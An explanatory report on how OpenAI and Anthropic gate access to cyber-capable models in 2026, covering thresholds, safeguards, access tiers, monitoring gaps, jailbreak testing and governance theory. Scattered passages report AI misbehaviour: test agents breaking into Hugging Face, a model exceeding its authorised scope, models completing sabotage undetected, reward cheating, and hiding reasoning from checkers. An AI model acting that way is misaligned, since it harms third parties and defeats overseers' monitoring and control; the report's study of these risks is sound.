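# Who decides which AI capabilities are released: access decisions by developers as a form of governance, and the case for outside review

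## What a capability gate is and how one works

The companies that train the strongest AI models, their *developers*, also control who can use them and for what. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep such models on computers they own or rent. Users reach them over the internet, through a chat product or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. Every request therefore passes through the developer's systems. The developer can block a type of request for everyone, give one customer a more permissive version, or keep a model for its own staff.

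A *capability gate* is a developer's decision about who, if anyone, can use a capability and on what conditions, together with the controls that enforce that decision. Gates apply to individual capabilities rather than whole models. In September 2026, for example, paying subscribers could use OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to repair insecure code, but OpenAI limited access to the model's most advanced attack-related capabilities to a small group of testers.

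To set up a gate, a developer must decide whether to offer the capability at all, and to which users. It must choose the *safeguards* (refusal training, automated classifiers, monitoring and account checks) that limit what those users can do. It must also decide in which products (a chat window, a coding tool, the API) and countries to offer the capability, and when, since a capability that is closed at launch may open two months later.

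Cybersecurity shows why simply allowing or refusing a capability is rarely enough. A defender who wants to fix a flaw must first find it, and often has to build a working attack (an *exploit*) to prove that the flaw is worth fixing. An attacker does the same work up to that point. The AI developer therefore needs a system for checking who is making the request.

### Testing the model against a threshold

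OpenAI documented its handling of Astra in unusual detail, so an outsider can follow the gate from the first tests to the rules for banning an account. The gate starts with a *safety framework*, a policy the developer writes and publishes itself. The policy sets *capability thresholds*, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer says it will apply stronger controls. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has a High threshold, for models that significantly increase an existing risk, and a Critical one, for models that pose a qualitatively new threat. The harms at issue are on the scale of thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

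In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can, without human help, find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity level in many hardened, real-world critical systems. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

Under the framework, OpenAI first runs automated tests with preset scores that suggest a model may have crossed a threshold. It can then order "deep dives", such as expert probing or outside evaluations. It tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the best available tools, to estimate what a determined attacker could get out of it, and treats the result as a lower bound. Testing is the first point that involves judgement, because someone chooses how long the model runs and with what tools, and too little time or too few tools makes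 the model look safer.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, records a score of 100% for Astra on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. The score is less informative than it seems, because in one task Astra failed with the assigned flaw and got in through a different old one it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second set from flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. On that set, Astra far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days in the process.

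OpenAI's own security experts then had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel. They could supervise but not give hints. Astra took 29 hours to compromise the browser, but the experts later found that this build lacked some production protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to compromise the official release. In the kernel test, it took Astra less than 12 hours to build an exploit that raised an ordinary user's privileges.

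The next step is to compare such results with the threshold. OpenAI first announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out the Critical level. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of evaluation results. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it designated Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level.

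A different company could have read the evidence differently. Irregular, an outside security firm, also tested Astra, and OpenAI published the firm's findings. On Irregular's test of real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its successes included zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. No score determines whether these results amount to "many hardened real-world critical systems". The framework leaves that finding to "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. OpenAI chose the cautious reading, but the framework would also have allowed it to wait.

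Only people within OpenAI's own structure exercise that latitude. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders reviews the test results and recommends what to do, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process. OpenAI may consult outside experts and consider their opinions as one part of the evidence.

A Critical finding also restricts development before any release. Under the framework, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. On 7 August, OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security controls and let the rest continue. It had already stopped some training for two weeks, after agents it was testing broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era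 of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, cites both the break-in and the early evidence on Astra as reasons for stronger containment. OpenAI restarted a large training run for later versions on 28 August, four days before the designation.

Whether this complied with the halt rule depends on whether "cannot rule out" was already enough to trigger it and whether the August controls met the required standard. Under the framework, OpenAI decides both questions.

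### Choosing safeguards

When a model exceeds a threshold, OpenAI lists the ways severe harm could occur, matches safeguards to each, and sets a measure of how well each safeguard works. It records the results in an internal Safeguards Report. The Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. "Sufficiently" has no numerical definition, and this step probably leaves the most to discretion.

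A gate's strictness can also depend on competitors. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI allows itself to lower its own. It must publicly announce the change, judge that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the other developer.

For Astra, OpenAI planned against two dangers, a malicious user and a model that takes harmful actions nobody asked for. Against the first it layered several controls:

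- It trained the model to refuse. On a test set of cyber jailbreaks (prompts that try to trick a model past its restrictions), Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.
- A fast classifier picks out conversations that touch on cybersecurity or biology, and a second, slower model reads those and blocks the dangerous answers.
- Other classifiers watch the model's internal activity as it writes, and can pause an answer halfway.

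Against the second danger, a separate monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding its instructions.

Four private firms tested these layers for jailbreaks and found none that met the criteria for a serious one. OpenAI ran its own searches with access to the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. It found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and added mitigations. Its leadership then judged the safeguards sufficient for a public launch. OpenAI released a summary of the report behind that finding but withheld details that might help an attacker.

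### Assigning access tiers

An *access tier* is a class of users who get the same version of a model with the same safeguards. OpenAI already had tiers of increasing access when Astra arrived. Daybreak, its *trusted-access programme* for security work, gives vetted users capabilities withheld from the public. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported on 10 August that members of Daybreak Blue got GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber restrictions, and members of Daybreak Red got GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive version for advanced work.

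The Red version responded to 95% of a set of advanced requests, such as chaining exploits together or bypassing a login. The Blue version responded to 2% and the ordinary version to 1.5%.

OpenAI began releasing Astra in stages on 3 September. Organisations in Daybreak got access first, and paying ChatGPT users and API customers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Some users resented the wait, and TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared the rollout to Anthropic's handling of its Mythos model, which it had limited to selected partners under the name Project Glasswing.

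It is easy to misread what the first organisations received. OpenAI started them on the full production safeguards, so they had the model early but without the withheld capabilities. Those went to a small group of alpha testers, and Daybreak Blue access to Astra was to come later. The arrangement, pieced together from OpenAI's launch documents, looked like this:

| Users | What Astra does for them in security work |
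|---|---|
| Accounts that OpenAI rates as higher risk | Refuses most dual-use requests, including many that it accepts from ordinary users |
| Ordinary subscribers and API customers | Reviews and patches code; completes 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits |
| Daybreak Blue members, after launch | Completes 92% of the same requests, but only 3.5% of the advanced set |
| Alpha testers, from launch | Advanced security work, ahead of Daybreak Blue |

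The second and third rows show what a gate does. Astra writes a proof-of-concept exploit nearly forty times as often for a Blue member as for an ordinary subscriber because of the safeguards around the model. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* said the general version would do secure code review and patching but would not create exploits.

The developer also chooses where to draw the lines between tiers. OpenAI counts a proof-of-concept exploit as defensive work that a Blue member may need, but denies that member most of the advanced set. A more cautious company could have drawn the line one step lower, and many security researchers would presumably have drawn it higher. The lines also change over time. In November OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a version of Astra trained for security research, and according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6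 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), that version went first to selected Daybreak Red customers.

### Verifying, monitoring and revoking

Tiered access does little unless the developer knows who is requesting it. OpenAI lets organisations apply to Daybreak for their teams, and individuals can verify their identity and request access. Members who do not switch on stronger account security get the standard version instead of Daybreak Blue. These checks are close to mechanical, but OpenAI also restricts access using labels that require judgement, since it must decide which applicants are "qualified" defenders and which organisations and countries are "high-risk".

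The trusted-access programmes still monitor vetted users and block the most dangerous categories of help. When any account passes a set level of risk, an automated system reviews it more closely, and sometimes a person does too. Repeated attempts to chain exploits are one warning sign. OpenAI can then add monitoring, move the account to stricter blocking, invite the user to apply for trusted access, cut off the frontier cyber capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. It concedes that this process is imprecise and will flag some defenders.

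The monitoring has known gaps. The monitor for unauthorised actions does not cover one of OpenAI's older API interfaces, and on some other API requests it cannot link separate messages into one history or pause the conversation. OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers instructed it to carry out certain sabotage tasks undetected, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI also warned users that its checks might stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious link to security.

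A gate can also apply to *internal deployment*, which is a developer's use of a model in its own work, whether or not anyone outside can use it. At the Critical level, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for internal deployment too. Before OpenAI let its staff use Astra widely as a coding agent, the model had to pass alignment tests (checks that it keeps to its instructions and limits) and go through a period of restricted use.

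### What a gate is not

Gates resemble several other practices that also shape who can do what with AI.

Publishing *open weights* means putting a model's parameters online for download. A developer can run every step up to that point, but afterwards it cannot withdraw access and has no accounts to monitor. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, point out that downloadable models can spread worldwide and cannot be retracted, so one bad decision may pose a threat indefinitely. Choosing whether to publish weights is still a decision about access, but the developer makes it only once.

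Moderation deals with single outputs, as when a classifier blocks one answer. That classifier is part of a capability gate, which also includes the earlier decision about which users' answers the classifier checks.

Prices exclude people too, but anyone who pays gets access, and the developer doesn't have to assess the buyer or the danger. In practice, prices and gates overlap. When Astra moved beyond Daybreak, it went to paying ChatGPT plans and API customers, so free users were excluded by price, and the gate could still restrict paying users.

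Under a capability gate, the developer itself gives permission for a release, whereas under licensing a public authority does so by law. Law can still affect how a developer runs the process. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Neither requires a developer to obtain a licence before it releases a model.

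### From GPT-2 to model access governance

The practice goes back to February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam. It then released larger versions one at a time and published the full model in November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. This *staged release* worked as a gate almost entirely by delaying access. Everyone except some research partners waited equally long, and OpenAI could no longer control who used the model once it had published the weights.

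With GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI switched to keeping the weights and selling access through an API, so it could treat users differently and cut them off. Toby Shevlane named this approach *structured access* in 2022 and gave a rationale for it. The developer controls how people interact with a system, so that they can use its safe capabilities without getting the dangerous ones or a copy of the model. A year later, Irene Solaiman argued that release is a gradient rather than a choice between open and closed. The gradient runs from fully closed systems through staged release, hosted access, API access and downloadable models to fully open ones.

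In 2024, Kembery and colleagues argued that a single scale of access is too simple because it suggests that risks and uses grow evenly along it. They split access into three parts: which aspect of a model a developer shares (such as its outputs or its weights), with which permissions and restrictions (the "style" of access), and with which group. This fits Astra rather well, since its outside users all get the model's outputs, and the tiers differ in the restrictions and the group.

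Kembery and colleagues also criticized earlier research for concentrating on public release and neglecting access for company insiders, outside testers and governments. They found little data on the effects of different kinds of access. They doubted that companies would govern access well by default, because responsible choices can conflict with their duties to shareholders, and they wanted developers to publish their criteria for widening access, rolling it back and not releasing at all. OpenAI has published a detailed definition of the Critical threshold. However, the system card's account of Daybreak includes no test for when Astra's advanced skills should move to a wider tier, only the goal of widening access as safeguards and verification improve.

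## Three ways developers restrict access: by name, by rule and by withholding

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI used three methods to keep their most dangerous capabilities from the general public. They invited specific organisations, published requirements and let people apply, and kept some models for their own staff. The developer makes the decision in each case, but the methods differ in how much outsiders can learn about the decision and whether they can do anything to change it.

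### By name: Project Glasswing

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead, it gave access to a group of organisations it had chosen, under the name Project Glasswing.

The reason was the model's skill at breaking software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview could outdo all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting flaws. Within a few weeks it had found thousands of zero-days, many of them critical, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave three examples:

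- In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and used in firewalls, the model found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.
- In FFmpeg, which a great many programs use to encode and decode video, it found a 16-year-old flaw. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the problem.
- In the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, it combined several flaws so that an ordinary user could take complete control of the machine.

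The maintainers of all three have since fixed these flaws. For many of the others, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the details. The hash does not reveal the details to attackers, but once Anthropic publishes them, anyone can confirm that they match the hash. Until then, outsiders cannot check most of the "thousands" of flaws for themselves.

The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who called the launch "very much a PR play", although he also thought that people were right to panic about its implications. Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, showed that eight much smaller models could detect a FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had presented as a frontier discovery. His result suggests that part of what Anthropic was restricting was already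 available elsewhere, but it doesn't refute Anthropic's claim, because Mythos Preview went further and exploited the flaw.

Anthropic listed itself and eleven others as launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use the model to look for weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source code. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, which covered most of the early work. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

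Anthropic said it restricted access because it expected similar capabilities to spread soon, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely, and wanted defenders to find and fix flaws first. It said much less about how it chose its partners. Its project page describes them as "the organizations responsible for the infrastructure billions of people depend on". That explains why a maker of operating systems is on the list, but not why Anthropic chose one large bank over the others, or Cisco over other makers of network equipment. The announcement contains no criteria that a company could use to judge whether it qualifies.

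There was also almost no way to apply for access. Maintainers of open-source software could ask for it through a separate programme. Anthropic told other security professionals to expect a Cyber Verification Program, but this would only relax the safeguards on a forthcoming, less dangerous model.

Choosing by name lets a developer that discovers a dangerous capability contact a dozen companies long before it could design a fair application process. A short list is also easier to monitor. The choice of launch partners is easy to defend on security grounds, since their software runs on a large share of the world's computers. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services, and participants could reach Mythos Preview that way. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether, or how much, such business ties influenced the choice.

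When a company chooses users by name, organisations must persuade it to let them in. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations spent the two months after the launch lobbying Anthropic for access. In April, the White House opposed a plan to expand the group to 120 organisations, but in June Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reported that Anthropic had invited about 150 more. By then, more than 200 companies and governments had access. The Next Web quotes Anthropic's answer to those still without it: "We are not confident that everybody should have access right now."

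Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually take over large security projects of this kind. It also promised a public report within 90 days on what the partners had learned and fixed. Neither addressed how Anthropic had chosen the partners.

### By rule: Trusted Access for Cyber

Two months earlier, on 5 February 2026, OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, its most capable model for security work at the time, and announced a pilot programme that began a different approach. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) proposed checking the person as well as the request, because defenders and attackers make many of the same requests.

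Individuals could verify their identity through an automated check to get fewer refusals. Those who wanted still more permissive models could express interest in a second, invitation-only programme. So even the pilot restricted access both by rule and by name.

On 14 April, a week after the Glasswing announcement, OpenAI set out the principle behind the scheme in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). The company says it wants to avoid "arbitrarily deciding who gets access for legitimate use and who doesn't". It promises "clear, objective criteria and methods", such as identity verification and the know-your-customer checks that banks use, and plans to automate them over time. OpenAI also says it does not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

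Alongside this statement, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained further for security work. It refused less often and could analyze compiled programs for malware and weaknesses without the source code. That ability is as useful to someone studying a target as it is to an analyst with a suspicious file.

OpenAI first gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to a limited group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. Other members of its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme could only ask for it, and most members got existing models with fewer refusals. The Next Web contrasted the roughly fifty organisations in Glasswing with the "thousands" of defenders to whom OpenAI offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, but OpenAI's own post gives that figure for the whole scheme. At the top of the scheme, OpenAI's practice in April was therefore closer to Anthropic's than the comparison implies.

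Members of the top tier could also lose some privacy. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* noted that OpenAI might require them to give up zero data retention, under which it keeps no record of a customer's requests. OpenAI's reason was that it could not otherwise see how they were using the model.

Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) listed 17 companies that had signed up, eight of them large banks or investment firms. Five (Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks) were also launch partners in Glasswing. OpenAI also gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the American and British government institutes that test AI models, and awarded grants to smaller security firms such as Trail of Bits and Semgrep. An objective test might well have picked the same companies, since large banks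 have big security teams and can easily prove who they are. Still, OpenAI's scheme is meant to avoid central selection, and it began with much the same kind of member as Glasswing, which openly used it.

OpenAI continued to release its specialised models to small groups. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) announced a limited preview in May. By August the company was running its trusted access through Daybreak, with the Blue and Red tiers. In November it released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group first. OpenAI says it trained the model to find and confirm exploitable flaws while keeping to the scope researchers set. According to Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, OpenAI limited access because the model could supercharge cyberattacks in the wrong hands.

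### What an applicant to Daybreak has to show

According to OpenAI's help page for Daybreak at the end of November, individuals can apply for Blue if they are at least 18. In a company, any employee can start an application, but an administrator has to approve and submit it. OpenAI may ask the applicant to verify its identity and describe its security capabilities and planned defensive work. it-daily's *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners* adds that members sign a binding agreement and that since September they have needed hardware security keys, small physical devices that protect an account against stolen passwords.

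An organisation that wants to use GPT-6 Cyber needs approval for Daybreak Red and then a separate approval for the model. OpenAI must then verify the organisation's security setup. API requests to the model must also come from network addresses on an approved list.

Much of this is as objective as OpenAI promised. OpenAI also states that no contract or purchase guarantees access, which at least in principle keeps decisions about access separate from sales.

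OpenAI has discretion in how it weighs an application. It names four kinds of factor: identity and trust verification, "risk considerations", the intended use, and "the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". It doesn't explain what the risk considerations are or how much each factor counts. The last factor has little to do with whether the applicant is dangerous. If two equally honest security teams applied, one at a company whose software runs in a million offices and one at a small regional hospital, the company's team would presumably do better on this factor. That may be a sensible way to spread limited access, but it requires OpenAI to judge whose defence matters most, and in April OpenAI had said it did not want to make such judgements centrally.

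Individuals can't apply for Daybreak Red, but OpenAI says some "may have access as an exception". OpenAI doesn't explain on the page how it selects them.

A developer can also change what a whole tier of users can access. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it planned to give Daybreak Blue members a version that refused less. By the end of November, Blue members got that version only if they belonged to an organisation that OpenAI had also approved for Red. Everyone else in Blue had the same safeguards on Astra as the public. For the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, Blue membership made no difference. A security researcher working alone could therefore meet every requirement open to individuals and still have no way to apply for versions of OpenAI's strongest models that refused less.

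OpenAI reviews each application and states that "Approval is not automatic." The help page tells members how to report a request that the safeguards wrongly blocked, but describes no appeal for rejected applicants.

### Anthropic moves towards verification

Anthropic meanwhile moved away from the invited list and in June released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos-class model. When a user asked Fable 5 for high-risk help in cybersecurity or biology, the system passed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that some legitimate security work would also go to the older model. Glasswing members could upgrade to Claude Mythos 5.

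In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) set out plans for a wider verification programme. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* stated that the new Fable and Mythos were the same model with different levels of safeguards. The same is true of Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which followed on 9 November. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes any difference between their scores to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened. On a test of scientific research, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%.

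TecAdmin (2026) lists the same two prices, $8 and $40 per million tokens, for Mythos 5.2 and the model that paying customers already use. So the applicant who gets Mythos 5.2 is buying the same model, not a better one, and Anthropic has decided to remove some of its restrictions.

An applicant for its cyber capabilities now goes through the Cyber Verification Program, which Anthropic expanded on 6 October. (Life scientists have a separate programme.) According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), it has three tiers:

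- *Defense Access* covers work such as analysing malware, responding to break-ins and confirming that a flaw is real. Organisations and individuals can apply, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days.
- *Red Team Access* covers authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems and the writing of exploits. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users. The target is two weeks, but high demand has made reviews slower.
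- *Specialized Access* covers attack tests on systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and transfers between banks. It allows up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government and sets no target date.

The evidence requirements for Red Team Access are the most rule-like part of either company's scheme. A firm that tests other companies' security can offer any one of several proofs, such as full membership of FIRST (an international association of incident-response teams), a recent credit in the public catalogue of known flaws, or a recognised testing accreditation. A smaller firm without any of these can instead show that it has been registered for a year, advertises testing services, employs two certified testers, and has a recent report or client reference. Anthropic prefers sources it can check independently and warns that a LinkedIn profile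 usually isn't enough.

A firm can see from this list which requirements it doesn't meet. This is an improvement on Glasswing, where a company outside the group could only make its case and wait. But Anthropic warns that meeting the listed requirements "doesn't guarantee approval", so they are only a minimum.

The October version of the same page gave general reasons for refusing an organisation. Anthropic wrote that it considers the nature of the work, whether it can confirm who the applicant is, and the applicant's legal environment, including the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over access. It also wrote that it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. By early December, Anthropic had replaced this list with advice that a refused applicant can try again after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence.

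That advice is more useful than the old list to an applicant who sent the wrong certificate. It does little for a firm that Anthropic distrusts because of the country it operates in or the customers it serves, since no certificate will change either. In October, such a firm could at least have guessed the problem.

Anthropic moved the Glasswing members from April into Specialized Access, the highest tier, without asking them to seek approval again for current models. New applicants must prove that they are authorised to test critical systems and explain which tasks they cannot do with Red Team Access. Anthropic has published no standard for vetting the original members, though it may well have vetted them closely.

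After granting an organisation access, Anthropic can narrow or withdraw it at any time "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. The policies are public, but Anthropic judges whether someone has broken them.

Some customers benefit from a restricted model without having their own access to it. Mythos 5.2 runs inside Claude Security, a product for Anthropic's business customers. An approved security firm can also apply to use its access for clients, provided its own staff run the model and the client receives only the finished work. OpenAI has a comparable partner programme for Daybreak. These arrangements spread the defensive benefit well beyond the list of approved organisations. But a security firm's clients depend on the developer to approve the firm and on the firm to accept them.

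### Withholding: GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. Reuters reported this in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal. According to Exame (2026), a Brazilian business magazine, OpenAI described the decision in a document of 18 November as a delay to allow more time to meet its safety criteria.

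This danger differed from the one behind Glasswing. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview mainly because of what a malicious user might do with it. A developer can reduce that risk by choosing its users carefully, but this helps much less if the model itself exceeds its instructions. An honest bank with excellent security could ask such a model to test one server and find that it had also attacked another. Applications and identity checks can't screen out that risk, which is a good reason to withhold the model from everyone until the developer has corrected the behaviour.

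After a fairly short wait, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November and rated it Critical for cybersecurity, as it had the first Astra. According to TecAdmin, the model launched with tighter safeguards, which OpenAI says restrict some legitimate security research. The Daybreak help page lists GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, but the only 6.1 models on it are the smaller Sol and Terra, so GPT-6.1 Astra seems never to have been released under that name. GPT-6.2 Astra may be a corrected version of it or a separate model.

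Withholding a model gives outsiders less information about the developer's decision than any access programme does. Nobody can apply to use the model, so there are no refused applicants to complain or compare their experiences. If the developer never announces the model, outsiders may not even know there was a decision.

### The dispute over unreleased models

The public learns about the next generation of withheld models largely from the people who work on them. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios on 24 November that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI feared their unreleased models were too unsafe to release. More than two dozen sources told Mills that the gap between AI's power and human control over it was widening dangerously fast.

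Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises two technical worries from the report. The first is that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests, can teach a capable model to get the reward by cheating, including by getting around its safeguards. The second is that the most advanced internal models increasingly hide their reasoning and sometimes give explanations meant to satisfy the people checking them. This undermines safeguards such as the monitor that reads GPT-6 Astra's reasoning.

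Some staff thought the companies could fix the problems, and others wanted them to stop training new models. One proposal was to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Business Today's *Stop training new models* describes another, which was to offer the models' abilities through narrower products for business, science and mathematics. According to Exame, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had publicly argued two days before the report for limiting the most powerful systems until they can be reliably controlled.

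The sources are anonymous, and worried employees may be more willing than their colleagues to talk to a reporter. But there were many sources, at two competing companies, and neither company dismissed the concern in its reply. OpenAI told Axios it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it had delayed a stage of training to strengthen security, and IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes it as saying it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Neither company announced that it would withhold its whole next generation of models. Some employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

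Withholding a model is expensive in lost sales, as that fear assumes, but the model may still be very useful to its developer. The mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, with the help of an unreleased research version of Claude. Exame reports that the communities around Lean, a program for checking proofs, said they had formally verified it. An unreleased OpenAI model helped to produce proofs for hundreds of other problems. These results bring the companies prestige and show that the models are in use.

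The commercial value of the unreleased models may lie in AI research, where they reportedly also surpass every released system. A developer can use such a model to build its next one while its competitors have nothing comparable, unless they have withheld models of their own. By withholding the model, the developer gives up some revenue but keeps a research advantage, and it may have less reason to hurry a release. A promise to keep a model in-house is therefore little indication of how much the developer will use it.

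Withholding a model also does not protect everyone outside the developer. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios. According to Business Today, the Axios report links unreleased models to the July break-in at Hugging Face. Hugging Face was not a customer for those models and had not agreed to any terms for their use.

### How the methods compare

The table compares Glasswing at launch with the two application schemes as of late 2026 and the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. "None found" means the companies' access pages and the press reports discussed above contain nothing on the point.

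| | Project Glasswing | OpenAI's Daybreak | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic, together with the US government for the top tier | OpenAI |
| Published criteria | A general description of the partners | Four broad factors, without weights | Detailed evidence for Red Team Access, but only as a minimum | None found for this decision |
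| How users are vetted | None found | Identity checks, questions about the work, account security | Identity or business checks, proof of security work, required security controls | No outside users |
| Reasons given | For the gate, but not for each choice of partner | None found for refusals | General reasons for refusal in October, gone by December | More time to meet safety criteria |
| Appeal for refused applicants | None found | None found | None found; can reapply after seven days | Nobody can apply |
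| Who can reverse the decision | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI |

The last row describes the companies' own arrangements. The US government can also restrict access, as it did when export controls made Mythos 5 temporarily unavailable.

The move from names to rules changed the middle of the table far more than the top or bottom. Applicants in November knew much better what to prepare than companies hoping for an invitation in April. But the company that wrote the requirements still decided who met them, and could change them from month to month. A second application under Anthropic's seven-day rule goes back to Anthropic. Neither company's programme page offers an appeal, even an internal one, to someone who did not make the refusal.

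## When a company's access decision counts as governance

Applicants whom OpenAI or Anthropic rejects can't appeal, but this alone doesn't make the rejection an act of governance, since companies often refuse customers without governing them. Showing that developers govern through their capability gates requires a definition of governing that extends beyond the state without including every business decision. Two legal scholars who wrote before these gates existed supply most of that definition.

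### Regulation without the state

Black (2002), in *Critical Reflections on Regulation*, argued that regulation includes much of the control that people and organisations exercise over each other, although people often picture it only as a government making legal rules and punishing those who break them. No government has all the knowledge or power needed to solve social problems alone, so companies and associations regulate too. But if regulation isn't tied to the state, the word can cover anything that shapes behaviour, including prices and customs. Black wanted a definition broader than government rule-making but narrower than every influence on behaviour.

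Black defined regulation as "the sustained and focused attempt to alter the behaviour of others". The attempt must follow "defined standards or purposes" and aim at some broad outcome, and it may involve setting standards, gathering information and changing what people do. It must also be intentional, which excludes market forces. A chip shortage, for example, can keep people from using AI without anyone regulating them. The attempt doesn't have to succeed. Black rejected definitions that require success, because under them nobody could call something regulation before measuring its effects.

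A capability gate easily meets Black's definition of regulation. Thresholds and usage policies are the standards, monitoring gathers the information, and refusals and bans change what users do. But a gym with a dress code also meets the definition, so meeting it doesn't show that a gate matters to anyone outside the company.

Klonick (2018), in *The New Governors*, adds the missing element, dependence. She studied how Facebook, Twitter and YouTube decide which posts to remove, using archived material, internal documents and interviews with people who had built the systems. She thought that the platforms were better understood as systems of governance, and that lawyers' comparisons to company towns, broadcasters and newspaper editors did not fit. Each platform has a central body, an established set of rules and procedures for judging posts against them, and each revises its rules under pressure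 from governments, the press and outside groups.

Klonick also considered what users had at stake. In July 2016, a live video of the aftermath of a police shooting disappeared from Facebook for a few hours. Facebook blamed a "technical glitch" and gave no details. Users who object to a platform's decisions can leave, or they can try to get a government, a newspaper or a campaign group to intervene. Otherwise, she wrote, they depend on the company's whims, although they need its service to exercise public rights such as free speech.

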